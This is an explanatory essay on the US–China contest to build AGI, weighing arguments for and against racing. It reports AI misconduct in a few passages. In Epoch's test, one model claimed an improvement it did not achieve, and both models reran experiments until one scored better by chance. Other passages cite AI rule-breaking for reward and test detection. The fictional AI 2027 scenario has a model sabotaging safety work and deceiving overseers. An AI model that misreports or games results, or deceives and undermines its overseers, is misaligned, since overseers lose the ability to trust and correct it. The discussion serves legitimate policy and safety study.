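# Will the United States or China develop AGI first, and does it matter?

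## What is being asked, and how the contest arose

American and Chinese companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and for about a decade officials in both countries have treated the technology as a matter of national competition. For many people in Washington and Silicon Valley, the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Saying who will build it first requires a forecast based on chips, electricity, money and talent, and events will more or less settle the question. People may still be arguing long afterwards about whether the order matters, because that is a judgment about power, values and safety.

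People who agree on which country will develop AGI first can disagree on whether it matters. An analyst may feel sure that an American company will get there first and still think it matters little, because a Chinese company will follow within a year. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, thinks such a short lead could be decisive. "It does matter who's first," he told a Harvard audience in November 2024, as The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported, because even a few months' difference "can get amplified." He expected AGI to act as a group of "AI scientists" that would advance research far faster than human scientists can.

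### What counts as AGI

There is no agreed test for AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists rival proposals, from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to a set of ten tasks from AI critic Gary Marcus and policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would take success on eight of the tasks as strong evidence of AGI.

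Proposed definitions of AGI differ even on what to measure. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses an economic measure. It has long described its goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," a line that Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, set beside the company's latest claims. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a psychological measure, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models in ten areas of cognition with tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. The AI researcher François Chollet rejects performance as the measure and looks instead at how efficiently a system picks up skills on tasks that are new to it, so a model could pass OpenAI's test and fail his. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) contrasts his view with Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI," which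 grades a system on how well it performs and, separately, on how wide a range of tasks it covers.

The problem of defining AGI became a practical one in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a threshold. Even on a single test, scores can depend on the software used to run it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The organization that runs the test warns that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

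Veterans of the field are just as divided over what counts as AGI. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early figure, reserves the term for a machine that learns much better than people do from much less reading. If Agüera y Arcas is right, the United States won years ago without visibly changing the balance of power. Bach's standard would leave the race open, and a lead in today's kind of model may then matter less than it seems.

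Secrecy also makes it harder to tell when a company has reached AGI. Within days of launching Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and credited it to an internal model more capable than Astra. A company could reach AGI, however defined, months before outsiders, including the rival government, heard of it.

### Terms and companies

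*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It is a higher bar than AGI, but many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, as Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser. Some of the largest claims about what the winner would gain make sense only if "AGI" is used that way.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes *compute*, the processing power that advanced chips supply for training and running AI. Nvidia sells most of those chips, and US *export controls* limit sales to China of the best chips and the machines used to make them.

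The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model processes information, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities. It requires the stronger model's answers to a great many questions, but not access to its parameters. *Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. The people most worried about misalignment tend to doubt that either country would control any AGI it developed.

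The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They keep their best models closed and sell access to them. Their main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), the e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

### From Beijing's plan to Washington's chip controls

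American fears of losing a race date from July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council describes AI as "a new focus of international competition." The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technology by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The council also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. Many of its goals for AI were domestic, including better medical care and pensions for an aging population and a new source of growth for a slowing economy.

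American technology and defense circles paid more attention to the ambition than to the admission. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from May 2026, collects early cases of companies citing the Chinese threat when they wanted something from the government. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead.

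The worry became official in March 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its report. Schmidt chaired the 15-member body, which included senior figures from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. The commissioners told Congress and the White House that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends held, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

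The Biden administration acted on the last of these. Three weeks beforehand, Sullivan (2022) explained the reasoning in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. The United States had used a "sliding scale," aiming only to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. Sullivan said this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, because so many other technologies depended on them, and that the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible." He took the sanctions on Russia, which had pushed the Russian army into using chips from dishwashers, as evidence that export controls could wear an adversary down as well as keep technology out of its hands.

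On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and the equipment for making advanced chips domestically, and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories without a license. CSIS, a Washington think tank, called this the most expansive export control action in decades and judged that it aimed to slow, "if not freeze," Chinese capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not mention AGI when it justified the rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It cited China's use of such chips in weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, in faster military decision-making, and in surveillance and human rights abuses.

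It is harder to establish how much they were nonetheless thinking about AGI. Transformer argues that it was part of the motive from the start, and points to the people involved. Jason Matheny, for example, had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the national security commission before helping to shape the controls at the White House. The evidence is clearer for the period after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the rules were issued. The idea then spread among officials that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give the first country to have it a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower or dictate terms to every rival. The AGI argument may therefore better explain why the administration kept the policy than why the policy began.

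### "Years, not months"

While Washington was tightening the controls, informed observers thought China was well behind. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) reported that Chinese researchers judged their language models to be at least two or three years behind the best American ones. The paper reviewed the Chinese models that had caused alarm. WuDao 2.0, from a Beijing academy, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but only because its makers had combined several models. Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, with only recorded demonstrations. Of the Chinese models the paper examined, 17 ran on Nvidia chips and three on Chinese ones. Censorship was another burden. One Chinese chief executive joked that his country's models could not count to ten, because eight and nine together recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

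The three were arguing against Altman and others who warned that US regulation might give China the lead, and they compared this alarm to the Cold War "missile gap", which turned out not to exist. Their argument gave them a reason to stress Chinese weakness. But Jeffrey Ding, one of the three, gave a somewhat smaller figure for a specific case. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he said Chinese labs had matched GPT-3 about one and a half to two years after its release.

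Confidence in the American lead began to slip before any single Chinese model had shaken it. Schmidt said in October 2023 that the United States was leading. By his Harvard talk in November 2024, he thought it was falling behind, and he cited China's subsidies and larger electricity supply. He said Washington had always known that software leaks but had hoped to hold China back through hardware, "and it worked for a while." Also in 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness," a widely read essay that described the contest as one for the free world's survival.

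### The DeepSeek shock

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. R1 matched or beat OpenAI's comparable model, o1, on several benchmarks. DeepSeek put the cost of development at under $6 million, about 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost. At least one American entrepreneur accused the company of faking the number to undercut US firms.

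Investors still took it seriously. On 27 January Nvidia lost 17% of its value, roughly $600 billion (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). Two power companies, Constellation and Vistra, fell even further, because their shares had soared on the expectation that AI would need ever more data centers. Investors feared that good AI might not need so many expensive chips. That is a different fear from losing to China, though the coverage mixed the two. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*, went further, writing that China might be about to eclipse the United States. Trump spoke of a "wake-up call," according to The Nightly's *How DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng caused a trillion-dollar tech wipe-out*. Dan Ives, a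 Wall Street analyst known for his optimism about technology stocks, was unmoved. In a note quoted by McKenna, he wrote that launching broader AI infrastructure was "a whole other ball game" from launching a competitive model for consumers.

The new administration still spoke of a race but meant something different by it. At the start of its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it declared that the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance," as Lawfare noted. But several of Trump's advisers did not believe that AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House AI lead, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. On that view, the contest is over *diffusion*, the spread of AI into everyday use, and selling chips abroad can be a way to win it.

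### Kimi K3 and the lost lead

By early 2026 American officials and executives had settled on an estimate that China was six to twelve months behind in AI. In April the US government's testing center put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. Then in mid-July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (the visible part of websites and apps). It also cost much less to use, and Moonshot promised to publish its weights within two weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened by declaring that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone."

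The same article gave reasons for doubt. Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of distilling its models on an industrial scale, smugglers had brought restricted Nvidia chips into China, and the American companies had stronger systems on the way. Trump threatened to block Chinese models from the US market, his treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions, and Beijing dismissed the charges as baseless and the threats as "technological bullying." In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, said that talent, infrastructure and resources explained much of Kimi's success, but that distillation can produce a model whose test scores overstate its understanding.

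DW also wrote that China had cut its lag from as much as five years to a few months. Five years is about double what Chinese researchers had told Toner, Xiao and Ding in 2023, which makes the catch-up look more dramatic. The alarm was soon out of date. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, after a run of American releases, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the reporters that the gap was "narrow and fragile."

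There are two broad camps. One holds that the United States must reach AGI first, because whoever does will gain lasting power and China's government should not have it. The other rejects racing, either because haste makes a disaster more likely or because, as *The Myth of the AI Race* argues in Foreign Affairs, neither country can achieve true dominance in the technology. Both camps draw on the same disputed facts about how far ahead the United States is and whether it can stay there. A long lead can be cited as a reason to press on or as evidence that the United States has time to slow down.

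## The case that the United States must get there first

People who want the United States to reach AGI before China usually argue that the winner would gain lasting power, that a Chinese win would entrench authoritarian rule, and that a wide American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. Each of these reasons can hold without the others. For example, someone who thinks AGI will spread too quickly to give any country lasting power can still fear what the Chinese Communist Party would do with it at home.

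### Lasting power

The fullest version of the power argument is "Situational Awareness," which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. It depends on an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the chapter on this loop, he starts from the fact that AI researchers can do their whole job on a computer, from reading papers and coming up with ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results. He thought AI could match the best humans at this work by the end of 2027. He also expected the companies to have enough chips by then to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading lab in 2024.

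He expects a million times more effort to speed up progress only tenfold, because experiments need compute, which would still be scarce. Developers had been making their algorithms about three times more efficient each year, so ten years of such gains in one year would make them 100,000 times more efficient. He compares that to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or from a preschooler to a smart high schooler, but starting from an expert. He thinks superintelligence might follow AGI within a year, and would still come by the end of the decade if the last parts of the job proved hard to automate.

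In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligent systems could bring military superiority by fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He writes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors would find its submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its launchers, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors.

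This is the decisive strategic advantage that officials in Washington came to believe in after ChatGPT appeared. *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with coining the term in 2014 and notes that advocates of racing seldom use it.

### What a lead would be worth

How much a lead grows depends on how much AI speeds up research. In a made-up example, the leader is seven months ahead when its AI begins to accelerate research. Before the follower reaches the same point, the leader makes progress that would have taken 70 months at the old pace if the speedup is tenfold, but only 14 months if it is twofold.

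Seventy months is nearly six years, well short of the gap between the armies in the Gulf War. At a tenfold speedup, a 20-year gap would require a two-year lead. That is within the one to three years Aschenbrenner discusses, but longer than the months he suggests might be enough. Even then, the 20 years would be years of AI research, and factories would still have to build the weapons.

The follower also speeds up. If it gets the same tenfold boost when it reaches the same point, it covers those 70 months of progress in seven and is still as many calendar months behind as it was at the start. The leader has to use its seven months to do something the follower cannot undo, or speed up more than the follower does, perhaps because it has more chips.

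Aschenbrenner credits James Bradbury with the best objection to the explosion. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to the frontier, apparently because they lack compute. Millions of automated researchers might likewise be held up waiting for experiments to finish. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics work on the wrong problems and do not know what the labs know, and that careful researchers can get far more out of each experiment. If Bradbury is right, the explosion would be slower, but whoever owns the most chips would gain more from it. Anthropic relies on this last point when it argues that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage."

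The United States is weaker at protecting its secrets, as Aschenbrenner himself insists. In *Lock Down the Labs* he predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. Google DeepMind, which he thought probably had the best security of any lab, rated its own security at level zero on a scale where only level four gave any hope of stopping the most capable states. A model's weights, its trained parameters, are just a large file. If China stole the weights of an automated researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and the American lead would vanish.

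*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes every leading American lab as "almost certainly" penetrated by China. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the think tank RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Anthropic also complains that Chinese labs gain illicit access to American models and use them as tools in their own research, so a leader that sells its AI to the public may also speed up its rivals' work. These risks are a stronger reason to improve security than to develop AI faster.

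The atomic bomb is the obvious precedent. The United States had a monopoly on it for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, sooner than it could have without espionage. The monopoly did not let the United States dictate terms to Moscow. Aschenbrenner, however, argues that American leadership in that period made it possible to build an international regime against proliferation. Defenders of the power argument can add that AI may help design its successors, which the bomb could not do.

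### Whether the loop has begun

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its AI timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given only even odds that AI could replace the best researchers before 2029.

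An 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent group that tests AI models, did the most to change their minds. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported METR's main figures in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Since October 2025, the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed about 80% of the extra speed to AI itself but called this figure a guess. The public version of its report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

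Lifland and colleagues convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. At that rate, a seven-month lead produces about 12 months of progress at the old pace. That is useful but far short of Aschenbrenner's explosion. Their forecast depends on the speedup continuing to grow, and their forecast dates have moved a good deal this year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised that figure to 75%.

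In October, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group, tested the loop more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Allowing for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method achieved no useful gain, although the model claimed an improvement in its write-up. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still failed to match its result.

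The METR and Epoch findings are compatible. METR estimated how fast a company moves when its staff use AI, while Epoch asked whether AI could carry out an original project alone. A model can save its developers months by writing code and monitoring training runs, without producing a good new idea. A tenfold speedup is harder to achieve because, as Aschenbrenner concedes, if AI does only 70% of the work, the people doing the remaining 30% soon become the bottleneck.

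Epoch's test covered only one method, and both companies have since released stronger models. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress "exceptionally fast." But when Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch's own work tasks in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR warn that such abilities are also getting harder to measure. There is fairly good evidence of a modest speedup now, but we can still only forecast whether it will grow tenfold.

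### Values

The second argument concerns what the winner would do with AGI. In its May 2026 policy paper *2028*, Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and to China's sale of such tools to other autocrats.

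Aschenbrenner goes further and argues that a dictatorship might never end, because a ruler with an obedient robot army and police force need not fear a coup or a popular uprising. He says he favors democracies because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can discover and correct its mistakes, not because their values are better.

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace," Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed an "entente" strategy based on this argument. As Transformer summarizes it, a group of democracies would build AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming democracies, and those that refused would face a superior AI-equipped military. Anthropic's 2028 paper has a more modest goal, a lead that lets democracies get "favorable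 terms."

Both versions assume that American control of AGI would be democratic control. But AI that can replace human enforcers would work as well in the United States as in China. Aschenbrenner writes that whoever controlled superintelligence could quite possibly overthrow the US government. A writer in Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that a democracy could gradually slide toward authoritarianism as AI makes it easy to gather information on citizens in the name of national security.

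The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made this worry concrete. The company wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes how the courts split. In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November.

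Either side can appeal to democracy. An elected government has a better claim than a private company to decide how the country's armed forces fight. But a government that will not rule out mass surveillance of its own citizens is asking for something close to what Anthropic fears from Beijing. It also matters that Anthropic could sue its government and win one of the two cases. The values argument holds as long as Chinese control would be worse, and the dispute does not refute that. But the dispute does show that an American win would leave open who in the United States controls AGI, and under what limits.

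### Safety

The third argument is that a lead would give the United States time for safety work. Aschenbrenner expects that developers may have to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or devote much of their compute to making sure they can control their systems. A country with a two-year lead could do this, but he thinks one with a two-month lead would almost certainly press on. He considers an early treaty fanciful, because each side would be too tempted to cheat when a few months could be decisive. He proposes that the United States win clearly first and then offer China a deal that includes a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

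Anthropic's paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match the abilities of that year's releases until 2029 or 2030. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind and China puts AI to use faster, which shifts the balance of power in its favor. Anthropic argues that a race this close would press companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

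Part of Anthropic's case is that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Those figures concern misuse, so they are weaker evidence about how either country's companies would handle a system that might escape control.

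The safety argument also requires a leader willing to let its lead shrink, and this is its weakest point. In Anthropic's better scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028. The company rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, but without one it is hard to say when a leader would feel safe enough to slow down. It recommends stopping chip smuggling, closing off China's use of overseas data centers, curbing distillation, and promoting American AI abroad. Each of these measures would help create or protect a lead, but none would require anyone to give up part of it for the sake of caution.

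A lead over China does not reduce competition between American companies. Aschenbrenner argues that a security precaution that slows every lab by 10% may well be worthwhile for the country, but a single lab that adopts it falls behind its domestic rivals. He accuses most of the leading labs of refusing even basic security measures for this sort of reason. Safety work has the same problem. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Lifland and colleagues, who expect the intelligence explosion in 2027, want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, partly because they think China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher anyway.

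### Different plans for winning

Others who want the United States to win disagree about how. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A government project might keep its secrets better than a company would. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, but critics noted that the 793-page report gave no evidence of this. They also found basic errors, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3."

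Hawks in Congress focus on chips. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said at an April 2026 hearing that the United States needed a "decisive lead." Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs a Washington policy group, told the committee that whoever had the best models and infrastructure would probably win "the 21st century," and compared selling advanced chips to China with selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) reported both men's remarks approvingly.

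OpenAI prefers to contrast "democratic" American AI with "authoritarian" Chinese AI, as it did in its advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times there and used the rivalry to argue for faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training. The plan itself aims to cut regulation, speed up construction and spread American technology abroad, and it does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Sriram Krishnan, one of the White House advisers who doubt that AGI is close, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong."

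Many of these people and companies stand to gain from what they recommend. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund alongside his essay. Transformer reports that the fund now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centers. Helberg advises the chief executive of Palantir, a defense contractor. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the Chinese labs for customers. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and some of them conflict. Tighter chip controls would benefit Anthropic and reduce Nvidia's sales, and both companies say that their preferred policy would keep the United States ahead.

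## The case against racing

Opponents of racing often accept that AGI would bring great power. Some think a race makes it more likely that no country will control the AGI it produces. Others expect a bid for dominance to provoke an attack before it succeeds. Still others doubt that China is racing to AGI.

### A race both sides can lose

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge made an early version of the argument in their 2018 paper "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage." They warned that a race could be dangerous and that, even without one, talk of a race could push governments and companies to cut corners on safety and crowd out discussion of how to share the benefits of AI.

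Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and that groups with inside information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before. They acknowledge that some people who tell this story believe it.

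In an October 2024 reply to Amodei's "entente" strategy, the physicist Max Tegmark called the race to AGI a "suicide race." He argued that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that both sides would lose this race if either built AGI, because nobody knows how to control it.

Rendall and his co-authors say haste would make this worse because a race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and people away from it. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety or for the public to debate the risks. They point out that some AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, and that frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them.

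The AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" scenario, published in April 2025, describes how this might happen. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research, but China steals one of its models and the American lead shrinks to a few months. OpenBrain's training rewards success at tasks, so its models learn only to appear honest. Researchers then find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety work so that it can design a successor loyal to itself. In one ending, the company applies a superficial fix and carries on because it fears China. The successor wins the government's trust, strikes a sham deal with its Chinese counterpart, and wipes out humanity in 2030.

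In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and starts again with models whose reasoning people can read. It has time to do this because the government gives it the computing power of its American rivals. The scenario gives some support to both camps, though it is not evidence. Rivalry causes the disaster in the first ending, and the company survives in the second because it is far enough ahead to slow down.

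The strength of this argument depends on how likely misalignment is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Supporters of racing can also accept the danger but argue that if only the United States slows down, China might build the same kind of system a few months later, perhaps with less care.

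### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives this problem a mathematical form. In the model, which dates from December 2025, two countries compete to deploy AGI and the first to do so takes the whole prize. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, and *p* the chance that the AGI is safe. If it is unsafe, each country suffers damage *D*. The expected payoffs are:

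- Deploying first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Coming second: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The damage term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. So going first is better than coming second whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, the prize is worth 50, and deploying costs 5. If a catastrophe would do 60 worth of damage to each country, deploying first is worth −10 on average and coming second is worth −30. A government that expects its rival to deploy will therefore try to deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Doubling the damage makes both outcomes worse but leaves the gap between them at 20.

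| Outcome for one country | Catastrophe costs 60 | Catastrophe costs 120 |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −10 | −40 |
| It comes second | −30 | −60 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Tan calls the range of prize values at which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region." In this example it runs from 10 to 70, and doubling the damage extends it to 130. For the same reason, he doubts that a limited AI disaster would frighten countries into stopping.

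Tan's model doesn't include the case in the table's last row, in which both countries hold back. A country that knew its rival was waiting would get 0 by waiting too and −10 by deploying, so verified restraint would be stable. The same is true throughout the suicide region, where deploying has a negative expected value by definition. Each country therefore does best to race if it expects a race and to wait if it can be sure that the other is waiting.

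Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND reached a similar result in 2025. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they describe the period before a race begins, while he models a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating. His conclusion that voluntary pauses will probably fail depends on that assumption and on the assumption that the winner takes everything. A pause that each side could verify might change what each expects the other to do.

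Restraint would still depend on both governments taking the danger seriously. If one of them put the chance of safe AGI at 70% instead of 50%, it would value deploying first at +12 and would deploy even if its rival waited. Tan also expects verification to work better early than late. Proof that a rival is far behind lets the leader take its time, but a country that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system in self-defense. He proposes sharing the prize. With the numbers above, the winner would have to give up about 46% of it to make each country as cautious as a planner who cared about both.

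The pressure to race grows if each side believes that its own AI would be safer. If a country thinks its rival's AGI has only a 40% chance of being safe, coming second is worth −36 and the advantage of going first rises from 20 to 26. The damage from a catastrophe no longer cancels out when the country compares going first with coming second, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe have the most reason to hurry. Anthropic's complaint that Chinese developers are less careful can add to this pressure even if it is true.

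American companies have shown some restraint. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, and Altman scaled back OpenAI's development that month. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, and both firms had released stronger models by November. Their caution is consistent with Tan's point that a leader can wait while its rival is far enough behind.

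### What caution would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote "AI 2027," accepts the race as a given and argues that safety rules would barely affect it. He looks at laws such as California's SB 53, which require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and protect whistleblowers. He estimates the tests would cost perhaps $25 million for a model that costs tens of billions to train. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would bring the total to about 1% of training costs, and he allows another 1% for the next round of rules.

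He estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which he equates to a lead of one to two years. Safety rules would cut that advantage to about 9.8 times, which by his conversion is a delay of three to six days. He thinks selling advanced chips to China would do far more damage, and he finds it odd that some opponents of safety rules support the sales.

This is a good answer to people who say that any safety law would let China win the race. But it does not cover the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner thinks developers may need during an intelligence explosion, which would use up a quarter to a half of a one- to two-year lead. Alexander notes that most people who want a pause want China to join it.

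### Sabotage

A race could also end in conflict before anyone reaches superintelligence. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published "Superintelligence Strategy." Four months earlier, Schmidt had told a Harvard audience that it mattered who was first, but the paper warned that a country openly seeking AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it.

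They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction," after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country has reason to act against a rival nearing superintelligence whether or not it expects the rival to keep control of the system, because a rival in control may dominate everyone else and a loss of control would endanger everyone. The threatened country could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centers. Because both sides know this, each should hesitate to try to build superintelligence. The three men recommended making the threat more stable, for example by agreeing on how sabotage would escalate and building data centers far from cities.

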